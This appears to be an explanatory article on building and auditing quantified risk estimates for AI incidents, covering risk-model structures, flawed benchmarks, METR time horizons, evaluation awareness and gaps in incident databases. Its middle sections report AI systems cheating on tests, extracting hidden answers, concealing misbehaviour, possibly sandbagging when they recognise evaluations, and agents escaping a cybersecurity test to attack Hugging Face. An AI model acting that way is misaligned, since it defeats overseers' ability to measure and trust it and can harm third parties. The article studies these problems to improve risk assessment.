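# Auditing Quantified Risk Estimates for AI Incidents When Their Inputs Prove Unreliable

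## What is a quantified risk estimate for AI incidents?

A quantified risk estimate for AI incidents is a statement of how often AI systems are likely to cause or contribute to harm over some period, and how large that harm would be. Developers make these estimates when deciding whether to release a system, regulators need them to set limits, and researchers use them to compare dangers. The nuclear power and aviation industries have used such estimates for decades. The practice is newer in AI, though the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI already stresses systematic risk modelling. Under their published safety frameworks, AI companies mostly measure what a system can do, such as whether it can find a software flaw unaided, and tie safeguards to the result. A risk estimate also has to cover who would use that capability, against whom, how often, how successfully, and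 how much harm would result.

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system causes or contributes to harm, or acts outside its authorised scope in the real world. Examples include a criminal using a chatbot to write better ransomware, if harm results, and an autonomous agent deleting a customer's database without authorisation. A risk model is the explicit structure that turns facts and guesses into an estimate of how often harm occurs and how large it is. The term never refers to the AI model itself. An input is anything the risk model takes as given, including numbers, ratings and factual assumptions such as "the filter blocks these requests", which people easily forget to list. A verbal verdict such as "low risk" is also an estimate, with very wide margins, and people act on it as they would on a figure.

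In an invented example, criminals use an AI system to attempt 1,000 attacks a year on small companies. An attempt does damage only if it gets through three steps: breaking into the network (probability 0.2), gaining administrator rights once inside (0.1), and then copying and locking the data before anyone notices (0.05). Each successful attack costs $10 million.

1,000 × 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 1 success a year

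1 success × $10 million = $10 million of expected harm a year

The 1,000 attempts are the exposure, meaning the number of opportunities for an incident. Depending on the system, exposure might be measured in uses, runs or miles. An incident rate is the number of incidents divided by the exposure, so a count of incidents means little without it. The idea is most developed in aviation. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) cites the American aviation regulator's rule that failures which would prevent safe flight and landing must occur less than once per billion flight hours, or once in about 114,000 years of continuous flying.

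Some of the $10 million may have nothing to do with AI, since criminals extorted companies before chatbots existed. Analysts therefore separate the baseline, the risk without the AI system, from the uplift, the change in risk due to the system. Suppose the same attackers, working without AI, would pass the third step with probability 0.025 instead of 0.05. The baseline is then half a successful attack and $5 million a year, and the uplift is the other $5 million. The split works less well for loss of control, where an AI system itself acts against its operators' intentions, because such scenarios have no baseline, as Murray and colleagues note.

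### Rates, probabilities and two kinds of uncertainty

If 1,000 independent attempts a year each have a 0.1% chance of success, the expected frequency is one success a year. The chance that all 1,000 fail is 0.999 to the power of 1,000, or about 37%, so the probability of at least one success that year is about 63%. Tripling the attempts triples the frequency to three a year, but raises the probability only to about 95%, because a probability cannot exceed 1. For rare events the two numbers are nearly equal (a frequency of 0.01 a year is very nearly a 1% chance), which is probably why people confuse them. For common events they differ, and an estimate that gives only the probability does not show whether to expect one incident or five.

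Even if every input in the invented case were exactly right, the number of successes would vary by chance from year to year. Risk analysts call this aleatory uncertainty. The same arithmetic gives no successes in about 37% of years and two or more in about 26%, so a year with no successes is weak evidence that the estimate was too high.

Epistemic uncertainty is a lack of knowledge. For example, nobody may know whether the third step succeeds five times in a hundred, or once, or ten times. Better data can narrow that range, but the number of successes will still vary from year to year. Anyone setting money aside for next year's losses has to allow for both the uncertainty about the rate and the yearly variation.

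### Trees, networks and random draws

An event tree starts from an initiating event and branches at each point where more than one outcome is possible. In the invented case, 1,000 attempts enter the tree. Of these, 800 fail to break in and 200 succeed. Of those 200, 180 never gain administrator rights. Of the 20 that do, 19 fail at the data stage and one succeeds. The tree shows a defender where attempts fail. It also raises the question of whether the 19 intruders a year who held administrator rights but failed at the data stage were harmless, as the calculation assumes.

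A fault tree works backward from the harm to the combinations of causes that could produce it. Its branches meet at gates. At an AND gate, every cause below must occur, so the probabilities multiply, as they do for the three steps here. At an OR gate, any one cause is enough, so the probability is 1 minus the product of the probabilities that each cause does not occur. If the attackers could also get in by telephoning an employee, with probability 0.1, and they tried both routes independently, their chance of getting in would be 1 − (0.8 × 0.9) = 0.28, and the yearly count of successes would rise from 1 to 1.4.

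Both kinds of tree get clumsy when several steps share a cause. A Bayesian network is a diagram in which each variable is a node, arrows run from influences to what they influence, and each node carries probabilities that depend on the nodes pointing to it. The attacker's skill, for example, can be a node with arrows to all three steps. If half the attempts come from skilled attackers, with 1.5 times the average chance at each step (0.3, 0.15, 0.075), and half from unskilled ones, with half the average chance (0.1, 0.05, 0.025), the average at each step stays the same. But the expected number of successes rises to 1.75 a year, because attackers who get past the first step are more likely to be skilled and therefore to get past the others. The main advantage of a network over a tree is that it can update on evidence. Once a success has occurred, the probability that a skilled attacker was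 behind it rises from 50% to about 96%.

Monte Carlo simulation handles inputs that are ranges instead of single numbers. A computer draws a random value from each input's range, calculates the result, and repeats this thousands of times. If the third step's probability could lie anywhere from 0.01 to 0.10 and the other inputs stay fixed, the results will run from 0.2 to 2 successes a year, clustered around those produced by the values the analyst considered most likely. The simulation carries the stated uncertainty about the inputs through to the results without adding information about the world, so if the stated ranges are too narrow, the range of results will be too narrow.

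### SaferAI's six steps

Murray and colleagues, most of them at SaferAI, combine all of this in one procedure. They treat risk as the product of how often a chain of events starts, how likely the chain is to run to its end, and how much harm follows. They built the method around cyberattacks. They and others then worked through such attacks in a companion study, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025).

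The first step is to choose scenarios. Analysts combine lists of attackers, targets and methods of attack; SaferAI's example lists give 560 combinations. The analysts discard implausible combinations (amateurs rarely attack well-guarded defence targets), favour those with a historical record, and include some in which AI would plausibly matter. This leaves a short set meant to represent the rest, which in the cyber study contains nine scenarios.

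In the second step, the analysts turn each scenario into a chain of quantities that can be estimated. They split the frequency into the number of attackers and the attempts each makes in a year, because AI might draw in new attackers or speed up existing ones. They break the probability of success into steps, much as in a fault tree. How small to make the steps is a matter of judgement. Small steps are easier to estimate and to match with a test, but they commit the model to particular routes and may exclude others that an expert might have considered if asked about the whole stage.

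The third step sets the baseline by using historical rates, case studies and incident reports to estimate each parameter's value in a world with little or no AI use. An expert in the field then reviews the estimates. SaferAI tested this review on one scenario by falsifying three of its twelve probabilities, with matching rationales, before sending it to a cybersecurity expert. For one stage, the team had replaced a most likely value of 50% with 85%; the expert called the figures "probably a little high" and suggested 60%. His comments on all three pointed towards the original value. This is encouraging, but the test had only one reviewer, and the team had warned him that some values might be false.

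In the fourth step, SaferAI chooses key risk indicators, which are measurable things from which an input can be estimated. Red-teaming (experts trying to provoke harmful behaviour) and controlled studies of people working with and without AI would give an analyst more information, but they are expensive and go out of date with each new system. Incident reports are still too scarce. SaferAI therefore relies on benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks, and picks ones that the best systems are not yet close to solving completely. The cyber study uses two, Cybench and BountyBench. Each parameter is assigned a benchmark, with its tasks ranked by difficulty.

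The fifth step, on which the estimate depends most, turns test results into uplift. Experts in a structured panel imagine an AI system that can reliably solve a given task but nothing harder, and estimate what the parameter would be if attackers had that system. They repeat this for about five tasks of rising difficulty. In the invented case, they might put the third step at 0.03 for a weak system, 0.05 for a middling one and 0.08 for a strong one. This gives a curve relating benchmark performance to the parameter's value, so when a new AI system appears, analysts can run the benchmark and read off the inputs without reconvening the panel. However, this relies heavily on the benchmark. In the cyber study, human experts made these estimates for one of the nine scenarios, and the team experimented with using language models in place of the experts to produce estimates at scale.

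The sixth step is aggregation. Each expert has given a best guess, a lowest and a highest plausible value, and a degree of confidence in that range, and the analysts fit a curve to these. For quantities such as harm they use the PERT distribution, whose mean is (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) ÷ 6. If the harm per success is most likely $8 million but could be between $2 million and $26 million, the mean is $10 million, which is higher than the most likely value. The analysts put the curves into a Bayesian network and run a Monte Carlo simulation, in which all the values in a given draw come from the same expert. The result is a distribution for expected annual harm, which supports claims such as "if a system scores above this mark, we are 90% confident that expected damage exceeds $1 billion a year".

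Murray and colleagues simulate only the uncertainty that comes from lack of knowledge, and leave out chance variation for simplicity. Their range therefore covers where the long-run average might lie, but not how bad a single year could be. They also say the method probably understates the total where a few enormous losses dominate.

The estimated risk was higher with the AI systems of the time than without them in seven of the nine cyber scenarios. Murray and colleagues nevertheless advise against using their exact numbers for decisions yet. They offer the figures so that experts can say precisely where they disagree, which seems the right way to treat them.

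### Networks for thresholds, and ratings in bands

In *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, a white paper from the University of California, Berkeley, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) examine how to tell whether a system has crossed one of the thresholds that AI companies have published. They propose a Bayesian network whose final node has states such as "Low", "Medium", "High" and "Intolerable", each with a probability that changes as evidence arrives. SaferAI's result is an amount of money a year, while this network's would be something like a 15% chance that the risk is already intolerable. Somebody still has to decide what "intolerable" means, which Jackson and colleagues call a societal question and not a statistical one.

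In keeping with their emphasis on updating, they suggest weighting expert opinion as though it were a small set of data. Suppose an expert puts the probability of success at the third step of the invented case at 0.05, and the analysts give that opinion the weight of 20 observations, as if the expert had watched 20 attempts and seen one succeed. If investigators then document 30 real attempts at that step, five of them successful, the combined estimate is 6 in 50, or 0.12, and the estimate of yearly successes rises to 2.4.

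The two groups' methods are more alike than the white paper makes them look. Jackson and colleagues prefer networks to fault trees, which they find too static, and to Monte Carlo simulation, which in their view typically needs established historical data. SaferAI combines all three, putting fragments of fault and event trees inside a Bayesian network and running the simulation on expert judgement. The bigger difference is how far each group has got. The Berkeley network for phishing is an illustration, and its designers concede that no standard method exists for turning test results into probabilities, while SaferAI's fifth step is an attempt at such a method.

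A third approach deliberately uses ranges instead of precise numbers. Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) argue in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* that an exact probability for an unprecedented event is false precision. Their assessors also break a scenario into steps, but then place it in one of nine likelihood bands, most spanning a factor of ten, and one of six severity bands, from "marginal but non-trivial" to "globally catastrophic". A table converts each pair of bands into a risk level from 0 to 9.

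The invented case, with a 63% chance of at least one success in the year and $10 million per success, falls in the highest likelihood band and the lowest severity band. That makes it level 4. Now change the exposure:

| Attempts a year | Expected harm a year | Chance of at least one success | Risk level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | $0.2 million | 2% | 4 |
| 1,000 | $10 million | 63% | 4 |
| 3,000 | $30 million | 95% | 4 |

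Expected harm grows 150-fold while the rating stays the same, partly because the bands are wide and partly because they measure probability, which has a ceiling, instead of frequency. An auditor could see such a coarse rating as a strength, because it often stays the same despite errors in its inputs, or as a weakness, because it doesn't show when something has become much worse. The rating also doesn't reflect the combined effect of several risks, because Wisakanto and colleagues report the highest level found instead of adding scenarios up. Ten separate dangers at level 4 are still rated level 4. They rightly object that averaging would hide the worst case, but a sum would avoid that problem too.

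### Where error can enter

An estimate can most obviously go wrong through its inputs. If the third step really succeeds one time in ten, the invented estimate should be $20 million, and checking the multiplication won't reveal the error. Some inputs also affect many parts of a model. Murray and colleagues assume that the tests behind their indicators are accurate. They add that if testers fail to draw out what an AI system can do, or the system underperforms on purpose, every risk model built on those tests will underestimate the risk. They expect this possibility to outweigh every other parameter once someone models it explicitly.

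A model's structure can be wrong even when every input is right. If the third step succeeds 5% of the time per try, as stated, but an intruder who fails can try twice more, the chance of getting through rises to about 14% and the yearly harm to $28.5 million. The attackers' skill similarly changed the result above, although all the averages stayed the same. SaferAI knowingly makes such simplifications in its models, which leave out, for example, the likelihood that more criminals will try an attack once it works more often. Jackson and colleagues point to another simplification, treating each step as either a success or a failure, which is why the model assigned no cost to the 19 intruders with administrator rights.

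Finally, completeness uncertainty is the doubt that arises because harm can come from scenarios the risk model leaves out. Bayesian networks can allow for missing causes within a scenario by including a "leak" term, which gives those causes some probability. In the invented case, a leak of 0.0005 per attempt would add roughly half a success and $5 million a year. Murray and colleagues set the term to zero for simplicity, while acknowledging that they have not included every path. Missing scenarios are harder to allow for, since the model has no gate for them to which a leak could be attached. Murray and colleagues favour attacks with a history when selecting scenarios, arguing that novel ones are probably a small part of the total over the next 12 months. That may well be true, but it is an assumption about events for which there are no records, and the dependence on it is not visible in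 the final dollar figure.

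## How do test results and incident records mislead a risk model?

A risk model takes most of its facts from tests of what an AI system can do and records of what has already gone wrong. Both sources looked more reliable at the start of 2026 than they do now, partly because several organisations that run or rely on the best-known tests rechecked those tests and published the errors they found.

Test results can mislead a risk model in four ways. Some tasks are defective, so a correct answer fails or a wrong one passes. Sometimes the tasks are sound, but the result depends heavily on how the analyst fits a curve or scores an unusual attempt. An AI system may recognise that it is being tested and behave differently. Even an accurate score can be a poor guide to the real activity if the test leaves out whatever makes that activity hard.

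### Defective tasks

OpenAI assembled SWE-bench Verified in 2024 from real change requests in open-source Python projects. For each of its 500 problems, an AI system is given the request and the old code, and it passes if its repair succeeds on automated tests it has not seen. Three engineers had checked every problem, and developers routinely quoted their systems' scores when releasing them.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a second check. The auditors had at least six engineers review each of 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least 59.4% of the problems had material flaws. In 35.5% of the 138, the tests required details that were not in the request. One test required a function called get_annotation, so a working repair that used any other name failed. In a further 18.8%, the tests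 checked for work beyond the request. For example, one request described a single bug, but its tests also checked for two others.

The 59.4% applies only to problems that the auditors chose because a model struggled with them. That is 82 problems, or 16.4% of the full set, and the 362 problems the auditors did not choose remain unexamined. If nobody could pass those 82 honestly, a perfect programmer would score 83.6%. The best published score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. Progress on the test may have slowed because scores were nearing that limit, so an analyst who took the slowdown as a sign that AI progress was levelling off could choose too low a success rate for next year's attackers.

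Memorisation raises scores, whereas flawed tests lower them. The problems and their original solutions are public, and every leading model that OpenAI probed could reproduce the original repair or exact wording for some of them, which means those problems were in its training data. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the auditors considered almost impossible. For one of them, it recalled a setting that appeared in a project's release notes but not in the request. Those 31 problems are worth 6.2 percentage points on a 500-problem test. An analyst can't assume that the two errors cancel, because the flawed tests are the same for every model but the amount of memorised material varies.

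OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead, a harder benchmark with 731 public tasks. The Center for AI Safety announced in *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* that it would track scores on the benchmark to ground discussions of AI safety. OpenAI then audited the benchmark in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks, and two separate reviews followed. AI agents supervised by a researcher found 200 broken tasks (27.4% of the whole set), while human engineers found 249 (34.1%). OpenAI put the share of broken tasks at about 30% and withdrew its recommendation. The analytics firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark from its index of coding agents in mid-June, as The Decoder reported.

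The best score on SWE-Bench Pro had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, which looks odd given that finding. A score of 80.3% means passing 587 of the 731 tasks, but only 482 to 531 were sound, depending on the review. So the top system must have passed at least 56 tasks that reviewers considered broken, or at least 105 by the engineers' count. Some broken tasks are easy to pass because their tests hardly check the requested feature, so an incomplete repair is enough. The engineers thought this was the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks (the agents said 4.1%). The earlier audit was unlikely to have found many such tasks, since it looked only at problems that a model often failed.

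In mathematics, errors in test problems mostly made AI systems score too low. FrontierMath is a benchmark of very hard problems from the research organisation Epoch AI. In May 2026, *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* carried a notice that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. After human review, the share rose to 42%. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* lists 135 corrected problems and 12 deleted ones, out of the original 350. *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that AI systems scored higher across the board on the corrected set, while their ranking was similar.

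The effect of such errors on a risk model depends on how the model uses the score. The FrontierMath errors matter little if the analyst only asks whether a new system is more capable than the last one, but they delay the warning if a rule treats a system as dangerous once its score passes a fixed threshold. In the invented case of the 1,000 attacks, the third step's probability was 0.03, 0.05 or 0.08 for a weak, middling or strong system. If defective tasks make a strong system score like a middling one, the estimate falls from $16 million a year to $10 million, and if memorised answers make a weak system score like a middling one, it rises from $6 million to $10 million.

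Broken tasks could be especially harmful in SaferAI's method, which ties expert estimates to tasks ranked by difficulty. Depending on how the analysts judge difficulty, a task that nobody can pass because its answer key is wrong may look like the hardest. Experts would then associate the greatest danger with passing it, and no AI system would ever appear to reach that level. Murray and colleagues used other benchmarks, so these particular findings don't apply to their figures, but they are a good reason to check those benchmarks for broken tasks.

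### Choices about curves and scoring

A benchmark score is at least a simple fraction. The time horizon, probably the most quoted measure of what AI agents can do, takes more work. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page on which this non-profit testing organisation publishes its measurements, sets out the method. People with relevant skills do a set of tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, while METR times them. AI agents then attempt the same tasks. METR fits a curve for each agent:

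probability of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^β)

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the probability of success is one half, so h is the agent's 50% time horizon. An agent with a two-hour horizon is expected to succeed at half of the tasks that take a person two hours. The horizon measures how difficult a task the agent can manage, not how long it can run by itself.

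In March, METR (2026) corrected a mistake in its curve fitting. The software had penalised steep curves, which made every curve slightly too flat. For a strong agent, which passes most of the available tasks, a flatter curve falls to 50% at a longer task length, where there is little data to constrain it. Removing the penalty cut recent agents' horizons by up to 20% and changed older agents' horizons less.

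A cut of that size reduces a 10-hour horizon to 8 hours, which makes little difference to a risk model unless the model has a threshold between those values. METR's own margin of error is often a factor of two in each direction. The cut causes more trouble for forecasts, because lowering only the recent points makes the trend less steep, and extrapolating carries that difference into every later year.

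METR went on to try other reasonable choices, and some of them mattered more than the mistake. Its results for Claude Opus 4.6, the top performer at the time, moved as follows:

| Analysis | 50% time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| Corrected standard method | 11 hours 59 minutes |
| Count every task under 15 minutes as a success | about 9 hours |
| Adjust for errors in the human times | 7 hours 38 minutes |
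| Leave out tasks available to the public | 7 hours 11 minutes |

In the second row, the agent gets credit for tasks it failed, yet its horizon goes down. This happens because a few careless failures on easy tasks flatten the whole curve, and a flatter curve crosses 50% later. Crediting those tasks makes the curve steeper, so it crosses 50% earlier. The horizon also depends heavily on the choice of 50%. At 80% reliability, the same agent's horizon was only a little over an hour. Anyone who uses a time horizon as an input to a risk model has to decide whether an attacker needs 50% or 80% reliability, which probably depends on whether a failed attempt exposes the attacker.

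The estimates change so much because there are few long tasks. In January, METR (2026) enlarged its set from 170 tasks to 228 and doubled the number that take a person eight hours or more, but only to 31. METR had timed people on just five of those. It estimated the other times, and it reckons that a fifth of its estimates are off by more than a factor of four. It has since marked all measurements above 16 hours as unreliable.

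Equal increases in time horizon can reflect unequal gains in ability. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) refitted the data for 26 AI systems without assuming that each doubling of human time makes a task harder by the same amount. Difficulty for the AI systems hardly rose between tasks that take humans about 2 minutes and tasks that take about 30. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains. An analyst who raises the probability of a successful attack by a fixed amount per doubling would exaggerate early progress.

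The widest disagreement came in June, when METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The system cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same set-up, exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods the task ruled out. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. Scoring such attempts as failures, as METR normally does, gave a time horizon of 11.3 hours (95% interval 5 to 40). The estimate rose to 71 hours (13 to 11,400) when the attempts were left out, and to more than 270 hours when they were counted as successes.

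Before considering any question about attackers, an analyst would have to choose among three options whose results differ 24-fold, and none is obviously right for a model of cyberattacks. Accessing files that someone has tried to hide is useful to an attacker, so scoring it as failure discards relevant evidence, but scoring it as success credits the system with long tasks it never did. The cheating rate might be more useful as a separate input, in a scenario where an agent goes beyond what its users authorised.

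METR considered none of the figures robust. It still concluded, based on benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend, that the system was not significantly beyond the state of the art. That judgement seems sensible, but because it relied on the trend, it would be circular for a forecaster to cite it later as fresh evidence that the trend had continued. In January, one of the main contributors to the original time-horizon study had already warned that many readers overstate the precision of these measurements (METR, 2026).

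### Evaluation awareness

Evaluation awareness is an AI model's recognition that it is being tested, which can change its behaviour. Anthropic treats this as an unsolved problem in its 2026 Risk Report, according to Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*. In some scenarios, the company's models recognised an evaluation and changed what they did. Anthropic thinks they may do so more consistently than its researchers believe, and concedes that its ways of measuring this are imperfect. A model might also sandbag, or underperform on purpose, because a person told it to or because a poor result on a test of dangerous abilities would improve its chances of release or reduce the monitoring it faces.

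Defective tasks push scores both up and down. Evaluation awareness usually lowers a risk estimate, because a system that hides an ability looks less capable and one that behaves well for the examiner looks safer. Running the test more often won't fix this. Suppose an agent completes 1,000 simulated office jobs without once exceeding its authority. If it behaves the same way at work, the true rate is probably below 0.3% per job, because at any higher rate there would have been at least a 95% chance of seeing a violation. Now suppose the agent recognised the simulation in 900 of the runs and behaved well in those because it was being tested. The researchers would see the same perfect record, but only the other 100 runs would be informative, and the limit would rise to about 3%. If the agent recognised all 1,000, the same record would set no limit.

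METR saw substantial situational awareness in GPT-5.6 Sol, including reasoning about the evaluation environment. The system also cheated and concealed misbehaviour fairly openly, which gave METR some reassurance that OpenAI would catch worse tendencies too. METR might become more worried if future models misbehave much less, because those models may have learned to avoid detection. An analyst would normally lower a risk estimate when the rate of bad behaviour in tests falls, but here the fall could mean either that the system is safer or that it hides bad behaviour better.

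People can easily blame evaluation awareness for too much. In its account of the agents that got out of a cybersecurity test and attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI concluded that they had become highly focused on solving the test. Kumari points out that OpenAI did not conclude that they knew they were in one.

Anthropic has tried to make its tests more realistic by building scenarios from real internal transcripts. It also wants evidence that doesn't depend on realism, such as monitoring after release. Neither gives an analyst a correction factor for test results. A risk model can include the probability that the system recognised the test, but someone has to estimate that probability, partly by watching the same system that may be hiding something.

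### The gap between the test and the real activity

METR describes its tasks as much cleaner than real work. They come with full instructions and an automatic check, and they need no knowledge of a company's history or people. A two-hour task in its set is one that a new hire or freelancer could do in two hours. AI agents did worse on messier tasks, and their scores dropped substantially when people judged the whole piece of work instead of relying on the automatic check.

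*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes these capabilities as also getting harder to measure. In November METR added longer and more open-ended tasks, which exposed some weaknesses. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that AI systems had to design new evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the evaluations useful. The systems were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

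Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, makes the broader claim that forecasts based on METR's chart dramatically overstate what AI can do in practice. He relies on data from OpenAI and Google about their own staff's use of AI. He says that inside OpenAI, the length of task that AI completed 80% of the time grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than the forecasts implied. Naam is a commentator arguing for a position, and he uses little or no data from Anthropic, which has not released equally detailed figures. But his evidence comes from real work, unlike most benchmark results.

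How much this should reassure an analyst depends on the harm in question. A break-in resembles a clean task because the attacker either gets in or doesn't, and finds out at once. Criminals can also choose the victims whose systems look most like the exercises. But the target in a test rarely has a security team that notices the intruder and changes the passwords, and in the third step of the invented case the attacker has to act before such a team does. If that step succeeds 5% of the time on a test range and 2% of the time against a defended company, the true figure is $4 million a year, while the estimate based on the test is $10 million.

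The tools around a model also affect its test score. CAIS runs every system with the same simple command-line set-up so that comparisons are fair. An attacker will use whatever set-up works best, so a score from a uniform test can be too low for a risk model even if it is ideal for ranking systems.

### Why a capability score is not a frequency of harm

Even if all of these problems were fixed and an AI system reliably passed 80% of realistic hacking tasks, an analyst still wouldn't know the expected number of successful attacks a year. A hacking score is direct evidence only of the probability that an attempt succeeds. The number of attackers, how many attempts they make and how much damage they do also matter, since no single factor accounted for most of the added risk in SaferAI's nine cyber scenarios.

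Two companies could release systems with identical test scores, one to 200 vetted customers and the other as a free download. The first might contribute to no attacks and the second to thousands. The outcome depends on who gets access, whether they already have better tools, how well their victims defend themselves, and whether the safeguards the analyst assumed are switched on. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) call for moving beyond isolated measures of capability for the same reason in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, which grew out of a workshop with 22 experts. Murray and colleagues also object to safety rules that rest on capability alone, on the practical ground that nobody can tell how much a safeguard reduces risk without measuring the risk.

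A pass rate is an unreliable estimate of the probability that a system will succeed at a given task. METR found that GPT-5 had a 50% time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, meaning it was expected to succeed at half of the tasks that take people that long. Among tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A modeller who treats every task as a coin toss will conclude that an attacker with three tries succeeds 87.5% of the time. Under the pattern METR found, with even odds on the mixed third, the figure is 62.5%, because repetition doesn't help with tasks the system always fails. The error grows with the number of tries, and automated attackers can make many.

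### What incident databases can count

Incident records avoid many of these problems because they describe events that happened outside a laboratory. *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance* (Santoro, 2026) names two of the main collections. The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor has catalogued thousands of harms, from deepfakes to health chatbots, drawn from news coverage largely by automated means. The AI Incident Database takes submissions, mostly press reports, and its editors group those about the same event. The MIT AI Risk Repository lists kinds of risk, both observed and potential, rather than individual incidents, and many of its entries overlap, so counting them doesn't show how often anything happens.

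The two incident collections are useful for showing that a type of harm is possible and how it came about. One well-documented case is enough to disprove an input of zero. The collections can also help an analyst find scenarios missing from a risk model. But they contain only incidents that somebody noticed, linked to AI and made public, so they are a poor basis for estimating a rate.

Under-reporting is the most obvious problem with incident records. A company that has paid a ransom has good reasons to keep quiet, and a job applicant rejected by a program may never learn that a program was involved. The share of incidents that become public also changes over time, which can create false trends. Suppose 400 incidents happen every year. If one in ten reaches a database this year, and a new reporting law raises that to five in ten next year, the count rises from 40 to 200 with no change in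 the harm.

Press coverage can inflate the count. If thirty newspapers write about one chatbot, the same event can enter the records several times unless an editor or a program recognises that the articles describe one event. Merging reports is also difficult because someone has to decide what counts as a single incident. A website that produces fake nude pictures of 3,000 people could be one incident or 3,000. A risk model that multiplies the number of incidents by the average harm per incident needs to use the same definition of an incident for the count and the average.

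Incident records may also not show whether AI contributed to the harm. Investigators can confirm a data theft without learning whether the thief had help from a chatbot. Santoro says that in hospitals, even a perfect count of bad outcomes after AI-assisted decisions would not show that AI caused them. Showing that requires a comparison with similar patients whose doctors had no AI. A risk model must likewise separate the baseline risk from the uplift due to AI.

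Better detection can look like growing danger. Epoch AI tracks reports to the CVE Program, a public register of software flaws, and found a dramatic rise in reports of serious flaws around late March 2026, when Anthropic gave selected partners access to its Mythos Preview model. The timing alone doesn't prove a connection. But if the partners used the model to find old flaws and get them repaired, software was becoming safer as the count rose. Incident counts can mislead in the same way when people start looking harder for incidents.

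### Missing exposure

Even a complete and accurate list of incidents would not show exposure, meaning how much people use AI. Santoro considers this the most important unsolved measurement problem in AI governance. If reported harms double in a year, the systems may be failing twice as often, or people may be using AI twice as much, detecting more harms, or reporting more of them.

Driverless cars are the exception because their operators know how many miles the cars have driven and American regulators require them to report crashes. Anyone can therefore work out crashes per million miles and compare companies or years, though it is still debatable which human drivers make a fair comparison.

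Nobody has settled how to measure exposure to deepfakes. It could be the number of synthetic files, the number of people who see them, or the number of situations in which a deepfake could do damage, such as an election or a bank transfer. No register exists for any of these.

The rate of wrongful rejections in hiring is also hard to estimate, even though figures on software use are available. Santoro cites estimates that 99% of Fortune 500 companies use software to track applicants and that over 90% of employers with such systems rely on them for the first cut. But these are percentages of employers, and calculating a rate of wrongful rejections requires the number of decisions that AI influenced, which employers don't have to disclose and software vendors don't report. Even if the average rate were known, a tool with a low overall error rate could still have a high one for a particular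 group of applicants.

In medicine, a rate of harm can be calculated per visit, per decision or per output. A hospital might record six harms in a year in which AI systems were active during 2,000 patient visits, contributed to 10,000 decisions by doctors and produced 300,000 separate outputs, most of which nobody looked at. The rate could correctly be given as 3 per 1,000 visits, 0.6 per 1,000 decisions or 0.02 per 1,000 outputs. But a risk model that multiplied the rate per output by a forecast number of visits would produce an estimate 150 times too low.

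The AI Incident Database is working with two research groups, MIT FutureTech and Arcadia Impact, on a partial solution to this problem. Santoro, who advises the project, says it will use estimates of the rate of harm and the scale of use to sort types of incident into phases, from rare through rapidly expanding to endemic. Assigning a phase requires less precision than estimating a rate, but it still requires some idea of the exposure.

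How much these gaps matter is easiest to see with invented numbers. Suppose that a database holds 40 incidents involving a certain AI assistant in one year. Researchers think that between 10% and 50% of such incidents become public, so the true number is somewhere between 80 and 400. The developer has not published usage figures, and outsiders put them at between 1 million and 10 million uses. The possible rates, in incidents per million uses, are:

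| Share reported | 1 million uses | 10 million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 80 | 8 |
| 10% | 400 | 40 |

The same 40 reports are consistent with rates from 8 to 400 per million uses, a fiftyfold range. Dividing the reports by the uses without correction would give 4 to 40 per million, which excludes most of that range. If ten of the reports may be duplicates and another ten may have had nothing to do with AI, the low end falls to 4 and the range becomes a hundredfold.

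Chance variation, which standard error bars measure, is small by comparison. A count of 40 is compatible with a long-run average of about 29 to 54 reports a year, a range of less than a factor of two. Collecting reports for another ten years would narrow that range but would not reduce the other uncertainties. Getting the exact number of uses from the developer's logs would take an afternoon and cut the overall range from fifty-fold to five-fold. No log records the share of incidents that go unreported, so experts have to estimate it unless someone surveys the victims.

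## How reliable are expert estimates as inputs?

Analysts turn to experts when they lack data on something they need to estimate. For example, no database records how many criminals would attack small companies if an AI system could do the hard parts for them, or how often they would succeed, but someone will still put numbers for both into the risk model. Expert elicitation, a structured procedure for obtaining probability estimates from people with relevant knowledge, at least makes clear who chose each number and why. Jackson and colleagues note that it is difficult to get well-calibrated estimates. An expert is well calibrated if the things she gives a 20% chance happen about 20% of the time.

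### Delphi panels

The best-known procedure is the Delphi panel, which researchers at the RAND Corporation developed during the Cold War. Each expert answers the same questions alone and in writing. The organisers circulate the answers and reasons without names, and everyone answers again. After two or more rounds, the organisers combine the final answers, often by taking the median. Anonymity stops the panel from following its most senior member, and the second round lets people correct misreadings and use facts that only one of them knew. But experts may move towards the group because they are tired or dislike standing out, and readers can then mistake the narrower spread of answers for better knowledge.

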